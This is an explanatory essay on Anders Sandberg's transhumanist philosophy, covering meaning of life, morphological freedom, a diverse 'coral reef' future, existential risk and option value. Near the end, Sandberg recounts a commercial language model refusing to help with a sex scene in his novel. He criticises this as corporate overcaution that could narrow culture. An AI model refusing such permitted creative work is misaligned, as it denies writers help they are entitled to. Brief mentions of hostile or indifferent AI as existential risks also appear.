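# Anders Sandberg on transhumanism and the meaning of life

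## What Sandberg means by transhumanism, and his 2014 survey of its answers on life's meaning

Anders Sandberg (born 1972) is a Swedish researcher who writes about the far future, technologies that could change human beings, and why anyone should want such changes. He headed the Swedish Transhumanist Association from 1996 to 2000 and received his doctorate from Stockholm University in 2003 with a dissertation on neural network models of memory. From 2007 he worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied humanity's long-term prospects under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, until it closed in April 2024. His work there included a technical roadmap for copying a human brain in software, written with Bostrom in 2008, and papers on drugs that sharpen thinking and on the neuroscience of love. He now works at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, where his staff page, *Anders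 Sandberg*, also lists risks of low probability and high impact among his subjects.

Transhumanism took shape as a movement in the late 1980s around the philosopher Max More and a circle called the extropians. In *Transhumanism, the Posthuman, and the Religions*, Mercer and Trothen (2020) describe it as an intellectual and cultural movement that advocates using increasingly powerful technologies to radically enhance human beings. Its organisations are small, and Humanity+, the leading secular one, has only a few thousand formal members.

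Sandberg defines transhumanism as the view that the human condition is not fixed, that people can and should question and change it, and that applied reason is the way to do so. This definition, which does not mention technology, comes from Sandberg and Diéguez (2020), *Looking to the future of technology and human being*, an interview that the Spanish philosopher Antonio Diéguez arranged in Oxford in June 2015. Sandberg regards transhumanism as an outgrowth of the older humanist project of improving human life, to which the modern period adds the discovery that people can, to a large extent, understand and alter the body and mind. More's online text for Humanity+, *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, is similarly broad. It counts the design of economies and organisations, and even psychological methods, as "technology".

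The definition combines a factual claim, that the human condition can change, with a value claim, that people should change it. Sandberg contrasts transhumanism with two other attitudes. What he calls apologist views, which may be religious or existentialist, hold that the human condition is good or that people must accept it. Pessimistic views hold that nobody can change it, however bad it may be. On ageing, for example, a transhumanist disagrees both with an apologist who says that growing old gives a life its proper shape and with a pessimist who says that no medicine will ever stop it.

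Sandberg answers the pessimist with evidence. In 2015 he thought it virtually certain that some future humans would have enhanced capacities, because so many technologies were in development that a few were bound to succeed, though nobody could say which. He conceded that progress had been uneven. Gene therapy had suffered setbacks, and life extension was moving from laboratory to clinic far more slowly than transhumanists had hoped. The apologist, however, can accept every forecast and still say that the result would be no improvement. To answer the apologist, a transhumanist needs some view of what makes a life good or significant, which was the subject of Sandberg's 2014 chapter.

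### Meaning of life and meaning in life

Philosophers separate two questions that people tend to combine in everyday talk: whether human existence as a whole has a purpose (the meaning *of* life) and what makes a particular life significant or worthwhile (meaning *in* life). Someone who thinks human existence has no purpose can still think that a nurse who sat with the dying for forty years led a more meaningful life than a man who spent those years watching television.

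The two questions overlap when people judge their lives against the universe at large. *The Benefits of Living Without Meaning Sub Specie Aeternitatis* reviews several philosophers who think life has no meaning from this standpoint, at least if the supernatural is left out. Some of them judge life on a human scale instead, and others recommend belief in God. The philosopher Iddo Landau argues instead that a life can look meaningful even against the universe if the standard is lowered, for instance by counting courage in the face of pain as enough, whatever its effects.

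Accounts of what gives life meaning fall into three broad groups. Supernaturalists tie meaning to God or a soul, as in the Christian teaching that people exist for communion with their creator. Subjectivists think meaning depends on what the person cares about, so a man whose one passion is his beer mat collection has lived meaningfully if he completes it. Objectivists think some activities are worth doing whatever anyone feels about them. They would doubt that completing the collection made the man's life meaningful, but would say that a doctor who helped wipe out a disease lived meaningfully, even if she found the work tedious.

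Transhumanists write about both questions. *IEET's Cosmic Evolution and the Meaning of Life*, an essay from a transhumanist think tank, expresses doubt that cosmic evolution supplies a meaning, since nobody knows whether science and technology will lead to utopia, dystopia or destruction. The essay still states a purpose for life, which it connects with the possibility of lives that are infinitely long, good and meaningful.

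### The 2014 chapter

Sandberg's chapter *Transhumanism and the Meaning of Life* (2014) opens *Religion and Transhumanism: The Unknown Future of Human Enhancement*, a book of essays mostly by scholars of religion, from the American publisher Praeger. The editors, Mercer and Trothen (2014), placed it first in a section on theological anthropology, the part of theology concerned with what human beings are. Sandberg's own list of publications still gives the book's working title, *Transhumanism and Religion: Moving into an Unknown Future*, and he stars the chapter there as one of the pieces he thinks are his best.

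Sandberg briefly summarised the chapter for Diéguez. He had reviewed what transhumanists say about the meaning of life and was struck by the range of opinion. He could find examples of nearly every well-known approach, "from existentialism to perfectionism to Christianity", along with some more exotic ones. (Perfectionism is the view that the good life consists in developing one's capacities to a high degree.) In the summary he does not name the writers he reviewed or explain how he sorted them, but the three approaches he mentions differ widely. Christianity is supernaturalist, perfectionism is usually objectivist, and existentialism, with its stress on personal choice, is closest to subjectivism.

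Sandberg's main conclusion from this range is that transhumanism in general has no unified value theory, meaning no single account of what is good for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. The technologies that transhumanists discuss are all means. A drug that slowed ageing would give people more years, but it wouldn't determine what those years are for. Explaining why an enhancement is desirable requires a more specific theory, so Sandberg prefers to speak of particular transhumanisms, and he names four.

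Existentialists hold that life has no built-in purpose and that people give their lives meaning by choosing, so an existentialist transhumanist could want the drug because it keeps choices open. Extropian transhumanists value continual growth and improvement. Their name comes from "extropy", which More chose as a contrast to entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. *What Is Cosmism?*, from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's *Cosmist Manifesto*, presents cosmist transhumanism as a practical philosophy of exploring, understanding and enjoying the cosmos, with joy, growth and freedom for all beings among its aims. A Buddhist transhumanist would start from the reduction of suffering, which Buddhists pursue by loosening their attachment to the self, so a drug that merely prolonged the self might be of little use, or even a distraction.

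So the choice of theory can change what transhumanists want as well as why they want it. In the more recent *Philosophies of Transhumanism*, for example, Sorgner distinguishes a "classic" transhumanism, which has a perfectionist ideal and which he associates with Silicon Valley, from a "Euro-Transhumanism" that gives up the pursuit of immortality and asks only for a longer healthy life. Both sides want medicine to slow ageing, but they disagree about where to stop because they value different things.

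Sandberg mentions existentialism among the apologist views, on which people should accept the human condition, yet he later lists existentialist transhumanism among the varieties he found. The two remarks are compatible if existentialism covers both a theory that meaning comes from choice and a mood of resolve in the face of limits that no one can remove. A person can hold the theory without the mood. If so, the case supports Sandberg's view by showing that an account of life's meaning does not by itself determine whether someone becomes a transhumanist.

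He finds the same pattern in politics. Libertarian, social democratic and anarchist transhumanists each combine dissatisfaction with the human condition and a separate theory of how society should work. He says transhumanism has no politics of its own, "save for a rejection of certain conservative positions". That exception also matters for his claim about values.

### Whether transhumanism has values of its own

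Several of Sandberg's colleagues have written as if transhumanism did have values. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, the printed version of his text, More (2013) admits that it is "a little daring" to speak of *the* philosophy of transhumanism when so many perspectives have formed. He still finds central themes, values and interests that give it a distinct identity, citing as evidence that definitions from different sources largely agree. His own 1990 definition uses the plural, "philosophies of life", but gives them the common goal of continuing and accelerating the evolution of intelligent life.

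Bostrom has gone further and listed transhumanist values. The core value is the opportunity to explore ways of living beyond the human. He adds conditions for realising it, such as global security and wide access to the technologies, and derives further values from it, including respect for individual choice and concern for the well-being of all sentient creatures. He has also argued that many people would be better off if they became posthuman, with capacities well beyond those any human now has. Sorgner, in *Is Transhumanism the Most Dangerous Idea in the World?*, treats the desirability of becoming posthuman as one of transhumanism's key premises.

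Disagreement among believers does not by itself show that a doctrine has no values. Christians disagree about whether they may fight in wars, and no one infers that Christianity has nothing to teach about killing; some Christians may have misunderstood it. A survey of opinions cannot rule out that some transhumanists have likewise misunderstood transhumanism. A further point would support Sandberg's conclusion, namely that someone can combine the core of transhumanism with each of these theories without contradiction.

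On his own definition that looks right. Vegetarianism is a closer parallel than Christianity. Some vegetarians give up meat for the sake of animals, others for their health, the climate or their religion, and there is no vegetarian theory of the good. But they all share a commitment to not eating meat. Transhumanists likewise share a value judgement, central to Sandberg's definition, that people *should* question and change the human condition. This excludes any theory on which accepting human limits is itself the good. Sandberg makes another value judgement when he tells Diéguez that being human is probably not the best possible state of existence. His claim that there is "no unified value theory" would therefore be false if it meant that transhumanism has no values.

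In the stricter sense, that there is no shared account of what is good for its own sake, the claim is fairly consistent with Bostrom's list. People can agree that they want the chance to explore without agreeing on what would be worth finding. An extropian might hope for new powers and a Buddhist for an end to craving, and both could support exploring. People can also arrive at Bostrom's derived values, such as individual choice, from many starting points.

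More's definition is harder to combine with other beliefs about what matters, because the continued evolution of intelligent life sounds like an end in itself. A Buddhist transhumanist whose concern is suffering has no obvious reason to adopt that end, and so might be only a doubtful transhumanist by More's standard while easily qualifying by Sandberg's. Part of the disagreement is therefore about who counts as a transhumanist. Because Sandberg's definition requires so little, he was likely to find a wide range of opinion, and a stricter definition would have produced a narrower one. That does not make his definition wrong, since he could reply that people who call themselves transhumanists are the best guide to the word, but the survey and the definition give each other less independent support than they first appear to.

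Outside observers have a different complaint. The entry on transhumanism in the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology treats it as a recent set of common ideals, or ideology. According to the entry, transhumanists see the advance towards a superintelligent, computer-based civilisation as part of a larger unfolding of intelligence in the universe, a "universal telos" (an overall goal) in which humans are one episode. This is an answer to the question of life's meaning, and some transhumanists do hold it. Sandberg's survey counts against attributing it to all of them, but he reports examples and doesn't tell Diéguez how common each view is. One Buddhist transhumanist shows that the combination exists, but we would need a count to know whether only a minority believe the cosmic story. The anthropologists may be right about what most of the movement's prominent voices believe.

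### The comparison with religion

Critics who describe transhumanism as a secular faith have a better case than a list of surface resemblances. They argue that it takes over religious themes and hopes, detaches them from God, and gives technology the significance that religion gave to the divine. Mercer and Trothen's account of religion sharpens this argument, though they did not intend it to. They write that every religion identifies a basic human predicament and has a corresponding idea of salvation. In the Hindu tradition they describe, the predicament is ignorance and the remedy is spiritual knowledge. In the monotheistic religions, the predicament is estrangement from God and the remedy is reconciliation. Transhumanism could easily be described in the same way, with biological limits as the predicament and technology as the remedy.

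Sandberg tells Diéguez that transhumanism, like many religions, is concerned with escaping the human condition, but that it differs from them in practice and has no unified value theory. He doesn't explain the practical differences, so the contrast rests mainly on values. A religion's idea of salvation includes a view of what the saved state is and why it is good, such as union with God or release from rebirth. Transhumanists may agree on what they want to escape, but they have no shared view of what should replace it.

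The obvious objection to this reply is that religions are not unified either. Mercer and Trothen themselves place believers on a continuum from liberal to conservative, and say they differ sharply over whether God works through science or in spite of a sinful world. If a religion had to be free of internal disagreement, few would qualify. Sandberg needs the stronger point that transhumanists disagree about the final good itself, whereas most kinds of Christians at least agree that it has to do with God.

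Religious transhumanists are the best evidence for that stronger point. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, which dates from 2006, teaches that God has ordained science and technology as means to human exaltation. One of its founders, Lincoln Cannon, argues that Mormonism makes transhumanism a duty, though by one recent count about 40 per cent of the association's members do not identify as Mormon. The Christian Transhumanist Association speaks of taking part in God's renewal of creation. In both groups the religion supplies the end and transhumanism the means, as Sandberg describes. The theologian Ron Cole-Turner even holds that the way to life lies in self-denial and a willingness to lose one's life, rather than in preserving and extending it, a view that few secular advocates of life extension would accept.

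Mercer and Trothen observe that most transhumanists think of the body as a machine in need of repair and improvement. Most religions reject this picture as too simple, so a believer has to rework the secular programme before adopting it. Most transhumanists thus share a characteristic picture of the world, even if transhumanism has no theory of the good.

*Ghosts and Gods in the Machine* makes almost the opposite criticism to the charge that transhumanism is a secular faith. It argues that because transhumanists typically dismiss the supernatural, they lack the answers religions give to ultimate questions, including those about the anxiety of being finite and the possibility of a higher power. Sandberg's position allows for much of this, since he holds that transhumanism in general was never meant to answer such questions alone. Individual transhumanists have to find answers elsewhere, and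 some find them in religion. More sees no obstacle to that. In *Apotheosis and Perpetual Progress*, a talk on the Mormon association's site, he calls transhumanism entirely compatible with spirituality and illustrates its humanist roots with Giovanni Pico della Mirandola, the Renaissance philosopher and Christian who praised the human power of self-transformation. Sandberg often quotes Pico too. He tells Diéguez that he does not take the religious imagery seriously but thinks the vision is the right one.

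## The case for an open-ended future

Sandberg quotes a passage from Pico's *Oration on the Dignity of Man* (1486) in which God tells Adam that he belongs neither to heaven nor to earth, so that he can be "the free and proud shaper" of his own being. Adam may sink to the level of the beasts or rise to the divine orders. Sandberg keeps the idea that people can remake their own nature and become better in ways that matter. He rejects the religious imagery and what he calls the linear Chain of Being, the old picture in which every creature has a fixed rank on a ladder leading up to God. Someone on such a ladder can only go up or down, and already knows what is at the top. Sandberg thinks posthumans could go in many directions, and that nobody yet knows what they would find.

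### The argument from human capacities

His reason for thinking the search worthwhile starts from a comparison with other apes. The argument in Sandberg and Diéguez has four steps:

1. Humans can do things that other apes never will, such as make art, practise science and philosophy, and take moral responsibility for their actions.
2. Nothing suggests that human capacities are the most that any being could have.
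3. There may therefore be valuable states and activities that humans cannot even comprehend, some of them far more important than anything people now know.
4. So it is worthwhile to explore posthuman ways of living.

Sandberg suggests that humans may be missing something without knowing it, just as chimpanzees don't know that philosophy exists. The safest part of this is the claim that human capacities are not the maximum, because it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had stopped exactly where everything valuable came within reach. There is probably a maximum, though. In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue that the value people's decisions can create is finite unless current physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways, partly because valuing something takes information and a finite amount of matter can hold only so much of it. But they put the limit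 far beyond even the limit on economic growth, so it doesn't support the view that humans are already near the top.

It is harder to show that people should look for such states than to show that they may exist. Exploring has drawbacks, and unknown states could be terrible as well as wonderful. Sandberg partly answers these objections by treating exploration as a way of finding out what is good. He distinguishes power over the material and mental worlds, which is only a means, from an accurate understanding of value. He says many transhumanists believe that people need more of this power to gain that understanding. The deep questions of philosophy remain unanswered after millennia, so humanity must either survive until someone answers them or create greater minds that can help. In the meantime, he thinks "becoming better at knowing" is a good strategy. It also suits a movement with no unified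 theory of value.

### Morphological freedom

Exploring in this way requires the freedom to change. In *Morphological Freedom*, first given as a talk in Berlin in June 2001, Sandberg (2013) argues that people have a right to modify themselves. He starts from a right to life, which he says would have little point without a right to seek happiness. People disagree about what happiness is and how to reach it, so they need freedom to try different approaches. That freedom requires control of one's own body, because a person whose body is under threat has to do whatever the threatener demands.

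Sandberg argues that because people are free and own their bodies, they have a right to alter them. If someone needs to dye their hair or change sex to pursue happiness, the freedom to pursue happiness includes the freedom to do so. He extends this argument to the brain. Thought is brain activity, so a ban on altering the brain would keep people from mental states they might otherwise have reached.

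A critic could accept everything up to the last inference. A right over one's body might only be a right to keep others away from it, as a tenant may keep strangers out of a flat but may not knock down the walls. Sandberg needs the stronger idea of ownership, which he takes from libertarian writers and from More. He is more cautious in a later chapter, *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body* (2019), where he grants that many people doubt that fundamental rights exist. But if they do, even as cultural constructions for protecting people, he thinks they would include life and liberty, and some degree of morphological freedom would follow.

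The right is negative, meaning that others must not interfere but need not help. If Sandberg wants green skin, nobody may stop him and nobody has to pay for it. The right also protects people from having unwanted changes forced on them, which he calls possibly the most compelling argument for it. He imagines a cost-conscious health official in a country with national health care, at a time when treatments can restore function to many disabled people. Many of them would gladly accept, but others see their disability as part of who they are and would experience the offer as an attack on their dignity. The official, who believes he is doing society good, would like to make the cure compulsory.

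Sandberg argues that banning forced treatment would not be enough, because an official could still denounce people who refused treatment as irresponsible and a waste of public money. He argues that these people also need a recognised right to have a different body, with legal protection against discrimination. In an August 2001 mailing-list reply, *Re: Morphological Freedom*, he complained that some transhumanists had angered disabled people by not accepting a right to remain disabled.

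Sandberg has a political reason for combining the freedom to change with the freedom to refuse. People support a rule against coercion only as strongly as they fear coercion, and that fear fades as a technology becomes familiar. A right that also lets people have treatments they want will keep its supporters. He adds that a central authority's mistake about what bodies should be like harms the whole society, while an individual's mistake mostly affects that individual.

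Critics of the 2001 talk, including the disability scholar Gregor Wolbring, replied that a negative right is too weak because it gives nobody a duty, beyond altruism, to protect people whose bodies differ. Sandberg regards this largely as the familiar dispute between liberals and social democrats over resources. But his own example gives the critics some support, since the official he fears could get his way by pressure rather than force. The protection against discrimination that Sandberg recommends also already requires more of other people than leaving disabled people alone.

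The right also has limits. The 2001 argument covers only informed, consenting adults, and Sandberg sets aside mental illness, embryos and deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems as hard cases. In Sandberg and Diéguez he requires that people be fully aware of what they are doing and that the change not harm the freedom of others. A ban would need evidence of active harm, not just other people's dislike, and he remarks that this is a high threshold in a world that allows cars. Changes so great that they produced a new person, or no person at all, would presumably be wrong, but he expects few people to want them. In a student survey he cites, 35 to 54 per cent were willing to enhance traits such as reflexes or rote memory, but only 13 per cent would enhance their empathy and 9 per cent their kindness.

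Sandberg finds a further limit on self-change in Pico. If the power to change oneself is the root of human dignity, it is also the one part of human nature that people clearly have to keep. Someone who used this freedom to rule out all further change would destroy what made it valuable.

The later chapter also links the right with exploration. A person who alters a complex system such as the body can only find out what will happen by trying. Sandberg compares this to John Stuart Mill's "experiments in living", in which people test ways of life and others learn from the results. He suggests that those who use the freedom may owe the rest of society a record of their experience. One of his examples is Todd Huffman, who had a magnet implanted in a fingertip to sense magnetic fields. Huffman had expected to feel static fields, but he was more sensitive to the oscillating fields around motors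 and power cables. He found the benefit hard to analyse because it had changed how he thought of objects.

Sandberg does not conclude that anyone *ought* to become posthuman. The Russian philosopher Nikolai Fyodorov and the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin were among those who held that humanity has a duty to move in that direction. Sandberg refers readers to his 2014 chapter for their ideas. He argues that such a duty would undercut morphological freedom because it would forbid changes in the wrong direction and make anyone who hesitated a poor contributor to the species.

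### The coral reef

On the scale of a civilisation, Sandberg hopes for many such experiments, carried on by beings that become less and less alike. In *The Mega-Diverse Coral Reef Future of Humanity*, Laurenson (2020) asked him to describe his ideal future, and he said he dreamed of a "Cambrian explosion of diversity", after the burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago. Posthuman offshoots would develop in different directions and interact like the creatures of a coral reef, some as big as whales and others as small as worms, forming odd partnerships and competing with one another. He wanted the opposite of a future stuck in one uniform or painful state.

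Sandberg told Laurenson that a reef also has moray eels and "nasty things coming out from the depths during the night". He called his view relatively pessimistic because he does not think such a future could avoid suffering. Some of his friends believe people should fix this. He doubts that people can fix all of it, but thinks the future would be worth it anyway.

Sandberg also told Laurenson about a long-term bet on ethics. Humanity may eventually spread so far through space that its parts begin to lose causal contact. The bet is on whether people will still be arguing about ethics by then, or will have worked out that there are, say, 17 fundamental, self-consistent systems. He didn't tell her which side he had taken. Laurenson objected that history had already run the experiment, when one small tribe became many with different cultures. Sandberg answered that humans are not very diverse,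 since some universals have stayed the same for 50,000 years. Beings that could modify their own beliefs, or share each other's experiences, would raise new kinds of ethical question. They might have something he calls "Consciousness Prime", which humans lack, and tell us that it is what makes life worth living. His answer suggests that he expects the argument to go on. Even if people did agree that there were 17 systems, they would still have to choose among them, so their ethics would not become uniform.

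Morphological freedom alone cannot justify the reef, because it protects adults who choose to change their own bodies, and most of the reef's inhabitants would be born or built into it without any choice. Sandberg therefore needs a reason to think variety is good for the world as well as for those who choose it. In a 2023 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Anders Sandberg on Exploratory Engineering, Value Diversity, and Grand Futures*, he says diversity is good in itself, so an ecosystem with many species would be better for its variety even if nobody saw it and nothing in it was conscious.

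He admits that a theory of this kind of value is hard to build, because there is no good measure of diversity. He relies partly on an intuition about repetition. A Cotswold village whose people enjoy their tea and cricket seems good, but after a trillion such villages, another one adds little. Someone who cares about the villagers can reply that the last village matters as much to its residents as the first did to its own. Sandberg's other defence, which he develops in his unfinished book, is that diverse, complex systems may produce new *kinds* of value.

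### "Grand Futures"

Sandberg began planning *Grand Futures* in November 2016, during a hailstorm on a Dutch beach, where a leadership school had sent people to walk in silence and think about their vision. Friends persuaded him to drop the first third, which covered how to solve all the world's problems. By 2023 the manuscript had reached 1,400 pages, and he told Hear This Idea that it was probably half done. The book does not appear to have been published as of December 2026.

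Nobody can predict what people will want in a million years, but physics restricts what they could do, so Sandberg looks for those limits. He uses what he calls exploratory engineering, which means working out from well-understood physics whether something could be built at all, allowing a margin for error and ignoring cost. His model is a paper from the late 1930s in which the British Interplanetary Society worked out how a rocket might take a person to the moon and back. The Apollo rockets looked quite different, but the paper showed that the journey ought to be possible.

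Sandberg gave several results in a mid-2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Matter spiralling into a rapidly spinning black hole can release up to about 40 per cent of its mass as energy, far more than nuclear fusion does, so a civilisation could continue long after the stars had burned out. It might end when protons decay, more than 10³⁶ years from now. Other calculations set limits on what could be built. One design for a Dyson sphere, a structure around a star that collects all its light, would need 27 times the mass of Jupiter in hydrogen for cooling. That is more than the solar system contains, so the builders would have to accept a less efficient design.

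Such figures show how much room there is, but not what would be worth doing with it. Sandberg takes up that question late in the book, in a chapter on what different theories of value would have people do with the universe. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he suggests that value has emerged in steps. The early universe was only plasma. Life may have brought some value, conscious experience brought pleasure and pain, and later came creatures that could think about justice. He asks why the process should stop with humans, who may be like primordial slime that thinks photosynthesis is the greatest value there is. This repeats the argument from human capacities, but uses the whole history of life instead of a comparison with apes. The conclusion becomes a little more plausible because it rests on several past steps instead of one. But the steps are few, and humans decided what counts as a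 step.

### Whether anyone can judge posthuman lives

The bioethicist Søren Holm, in "Evaluating the posthuman future", raises a problem for any argument of this kind. To prefer one life to another, a person has to compare them, which requires some grasp of both. Sandberg says that the most important posthuman states may be beyond human comprehension. If so, people cannot judge them to be better than human life, and the bare possibility that they are valuable gives no reason to choose them. The comparison with apes does not help, because humans already know what a life with philosophy is like, while a chimpanzee deciding whether to become human would not.

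Sandberg can begin to reply with an idea he takes from Bostrom. People may not now see the value of some states that they would want to want if they were properly acquainted with them. On this view, whether a state is good for someone depends on how that person would respond after getting to know it, so present ignorance does not count against it. Similarly, a child who cannot see the point of novels may still have a reason to learn to read. But the child's parents can read and can tell her that it is worth the trouble, while the first posthumans would have nobody to ask.

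They could go slowly instead. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that he would not mind turning into a very different future person if he developed in an appropriate way and endorsed every step. People would take a short step, as Huffman did with his magnet, and compare their life afterwards with the one they remembered, so nobody would have to judge an incomprehensible life. This answers Holm fairly well for changes that add a sense or improve memory. It works much less well for changes to what a person wants, because someone who has altered their own motives may endorse the result merely because of the alteration. Sandberg set aside these cases, among others, in 2001.

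Exploring a possible future takes less justification than preferring it, even when nobody can judge the outcome. A geologist can have good reason to drill without believing that there is oil below. Sandberg concludes only in favor of exploration, so his conclusion can survive Holm's objection if the experiments are small, voluntary and possible to abandon. The objection is a bigger problem for his stronger claims, such as his remark that being human is probably not the best state of existence. It also exposes an asymmetry in how he tells the history of value. Consciousness brought pain along with pleasure, and a further step could likewise bring a new kind of harm. Someone who cannot understand the next value cannot rule out that the harm would be greater.

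### Suffering as the price of diversity

We don't need to speculate in this way about pain, since Sandberg himself expects it on the reef. He says the future would be worth it, but the creature in the eel's jaws would not be the one enjoying the variety. Many people think the happiness of others, however numerous, cannot make up for one being's suffering, at least when that suffering is severe.

Sandberg states the objection forcefully to 80,000 Hours. If humanity covered millions of planets with jungle, the animals there would probably suffer a great deal, and total suffering in the universe would rise. Anyone who gives priority to reducing suffering should oppose the expansion. Someone who thinks in terms of rules might forbid any step that raised the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, and would let humanity spread only as far as it had to for safety.

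He replies that people are too uncertain about ethics to stake everything on one answer, and should hedge. Some could live in modest, sustainable villages while others built Dyson spheres, and one of these futures might turn out to be right. He points to the Amish, who maintain a deliberately humble way of life under the protection of US law. Groups that object to each other's way of life can make deals, for example to leave the sky above a village dark.

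Hedging works well between people who each want a different good, because each of them can have a share. It does much less for someone who wants suffering to stop, because giving them a galaxy without suffering doesn't reduce the pain in the next one. Sandberg uses the term "nosy preferences" for being upset that others are having fun in ways you disapprove of. Concern for an animal in pain is different, because the animal would object too if it could. He grants that the conflict is real when he imagines a civilisation that cares only about reducing suffering. It would have a reason to take resources from neighbours who caused pain, even if they made things better on average.

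A better defence of the reef is that removing all suffering might require a single power over everyone. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that systems which force everyone to do the same thing are "terrifyingly dangerous", and that even slightly bad values in such a system could lose most of the future. That is a reason to fear such a power, though it doesn't show that the present mixture of good and bad is acceptable. A variety of minds and cultures need not depend on predators as real reefs do, so a future could contain many kinds of beings and still limit how badly any of them may suffer. But someone would have to enforce that limit across a civilisation so large that, as Sandberg points out, news could take a billion years to cross it.

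## Keeping humanity's options open

None of these futures can happen if humanity dies out first, and Sandberg has spent much of his career studying how it might. In Sandberg and Diéguez, he says this worry follows from his hope about technology. If the human condition can change deeply, it can also change for the worse or disappear. If people's actions influence the outcome, people are responsible for it. The more the future could hold, the more humanity would lose if something cut it off. Protecting the future from accidents and deliberate threats therefore becomes a top priority.

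The optimism in this argument is about how good the future could be, not how likely it is to go well. Someone who was sure of a good outcome would have no reason to worry. A person with no hopes for posthumans could still want to stop a deadly pandemic for the sake of the eight billion people now alive, so Sandberg went too far when he told 80,000 Hours that you have to be optimistic about the future to want to save it. Optimism adds a reason to consider extinction far worse than other disasters, but only for those who think it is a loss when good lives are never lived. Anyone who thinks a loss must be a loss *to* somebody would count only the deaths of the living.

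Sandberg ranks disasters by the lasting damage they would do to humanity's potential. In the unNatural Selection podcast interview *Intelligence Eats Reality*, he says that an event that killed 99 per cent of humanity would be horrible but not existential, since the survivors could recover. A stable worldwide surveillance state could be existential without killing everyone, because it might permanently stop humanity from developing. He told Diéguez that existential risks have "an overwhelming moral importance", and he put climate change in a lower class because it will probably make the future worse without destroying its potential, though he allowed a small chance that extreme warming would do more.

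Sandberg worries most about dangers from the kinds of technology transhumanists hope for, especially engineered viruses and artificial intelligence that is indifferent to human goals. He wants researchers to look for safer designs before such technologies exist, because there may be no second chance afterwards.

Sandberg also recommends having several civilisations, so that if one fails, the others can resettle its territory. He told 80,000 Hours that the risk of collapse doesn't seem to grow as a civilisation ages, which suggests that civilisations fall through bad luck rather than accumulated decay. Bad luck is hard to guard against, so having other civilisations in reserve may be the best protection. A self-sufficient colony on Mars or the Moon would be a start. The scattered, varied future he hopes for would therefore also be harder to destroy, though a hostile AI that could travel between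 stars would still threaten every civilisation in it.

### Surviving until people know more

Sandberg thinks the deep questions about value are still open, which gives him another reason to protect the future, even without confidence that it will be good. Extinction would end the search for answers, and so would permanently committing to one way of life before anyone knew whether it was the right one. His argument therefore supports putting off irreversible choices where possible, although he is less explicit about this than about survival.

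When Sandberg defends backup plans to Diéguez, he describes something close to what economists call option value (the extra worth of keeping a choice open), though he does not use the term. He says that adapting to a changed climate, making bodies more resilient and learning to live on fewer resources would all improve humanity's position, even though most transhumanists would prefer a healthy, rich planet where people never needed these measures. Some environmentalists oppose research on geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) because they fear that a fallback would make people careless. Sandberg thinks they exaggerate this danger and prevent everyone from learning what the options are.

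A made-up example, which is not Sandberg's, shows how waiting can be better than choosing now. Suppose humanity must choose between path A, which is worth 10, and path B, which is equally likely to be worth 0 or 30 and so is worth 15 on average. If humanity has to choose now, it should choose B, for an expected value of 15. If it can wait until it learns what B is worth, it will choose B if B is worth 30 and A otherwise, which raises the expected value to 20. Even if waiting reduces that value by 1, the result is 19, which is still more than 15.

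Waiting does have drawbacks on the scale Sandberg thinks about. He told 80,000 Hours that the universe is slowly using up its deuterium, a form of hydrogen that could serve as fuel, and that in a few hundred billion years the expansion of space will put other galaxy clusters out of reach. These losses are slow, but he thinks there may be faster ones. He also thinks people will have to settle some standards before they spread out through space, because the distances will make it so hard to agree later. Groups that leave without common rules have in effect chosen to have none, so people can't simply put off these decisions.

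### Who inherits the options

The example assumes that whoever chooses later will learn the truth and act on it. Suppose instead that they do so only with probability *q*, and otherwise land on A or B at random, which is worth 12.5 on average. Waiting is then worth

20*q* + 12.5(1 − *q*) − 1 = 11.5 + 7.5*q*

and this is more than 15 only if *q* is above about 0.47. A civilisation that gave its successors a 40 per cent chance of choosing well should commit now, even though it knows less than they will.

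*The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* makes the main objection to keeping options open, which is that if things go badly wrong, as people fear, the options pass to someone who will not use them well, rather than to careful thinkers with good intentions. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* adds that indifferent or malicious agents, who probably control most of the really bad futures, would decide worse than people could today. In the example, a malicious chooser would always pick the worse path, for an average of 5, and *q* would have to exceed 0.73 for waiting to be worthwhile.

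The same essay still favours preventing extinction, but for a different reason. Future agents will probably care about some of the things people value now, and they are very unlikely to value exactly what people now consider harmful. Survival can therefore be worth a great deal even if the options it preserves are worth little.

Sandberg's best answer is to try to raise *q*. He told unNatural Selection that the most powerful near-term enhancement may be better thinking, gained from decision-support software or training in critical thinking rather than from a brain implant. Longer lives without better judgement would just give shortsighted people more time to repeat their mistakes. So enhancement is part of the case for waiting. But better reasoning does not make a malicious person kind, and hardly anyone in the survey Sandberg cites wanted to enhance their kindness.

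Another option is to change the timing of irreversible decisions. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests postponing or accelerating them so that people make them better. One of its examples is an international agreement on AI rules or computing power that would give humanity more time to deliberate before artificial general intelligence arrives. Speeding up a decision makes sense when the people in charge now are wiser than their likely successors. Sandberg's preference for openness depends on expecting the successors to be wiser, or on being able to make them so.

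### Lock-in and the price of safety

Sandberg told Laurenson that he dreads "attractor states" that would drag humanity into something "eternally homogenous, painful, or bad". In mathematics, an attractor is a state that a system tends towards from many starting points and then stays in. A civilisation could reach one without anyone choosing it. A uniform state might be quite pleasant, but Sandberg believes that diversity is good in itself, and his argument from ignorance gives another reason to fear uniformity. If everyone lives in the same way, they have nobody to compare themselves with and may never discover that they have made a mistake.

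Sandberg gave a mild example in the Future of Life Institute's *What Happens After Superintelligence?*, a podcast from July 2025. A commercial language model would help him write a novel until he got to the sex scene. He put this down to American companies' fear of lawsuits and bad reviews, and suspected that European companies would have been stricter about violence. If writers leave such scenes out, the next models will learn from text that contains fewer of them, and the restriction will become harder to undo. Sandberg granted that people have avoided similar limits on images by running their own models. But the same process could affect moral and political ideas, and people might not notice what was missing.

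In the past, change tended to catch the powerful by surprise. Sandberg suggests that Europe's kings would have opposed the Industrial Revolution if they had known it would lead to parliaments, and that the political parties of the 1970s would have stopped the internet. He fears that surveillance and control over culture could now let those in power preserve the existing order far more effectively.

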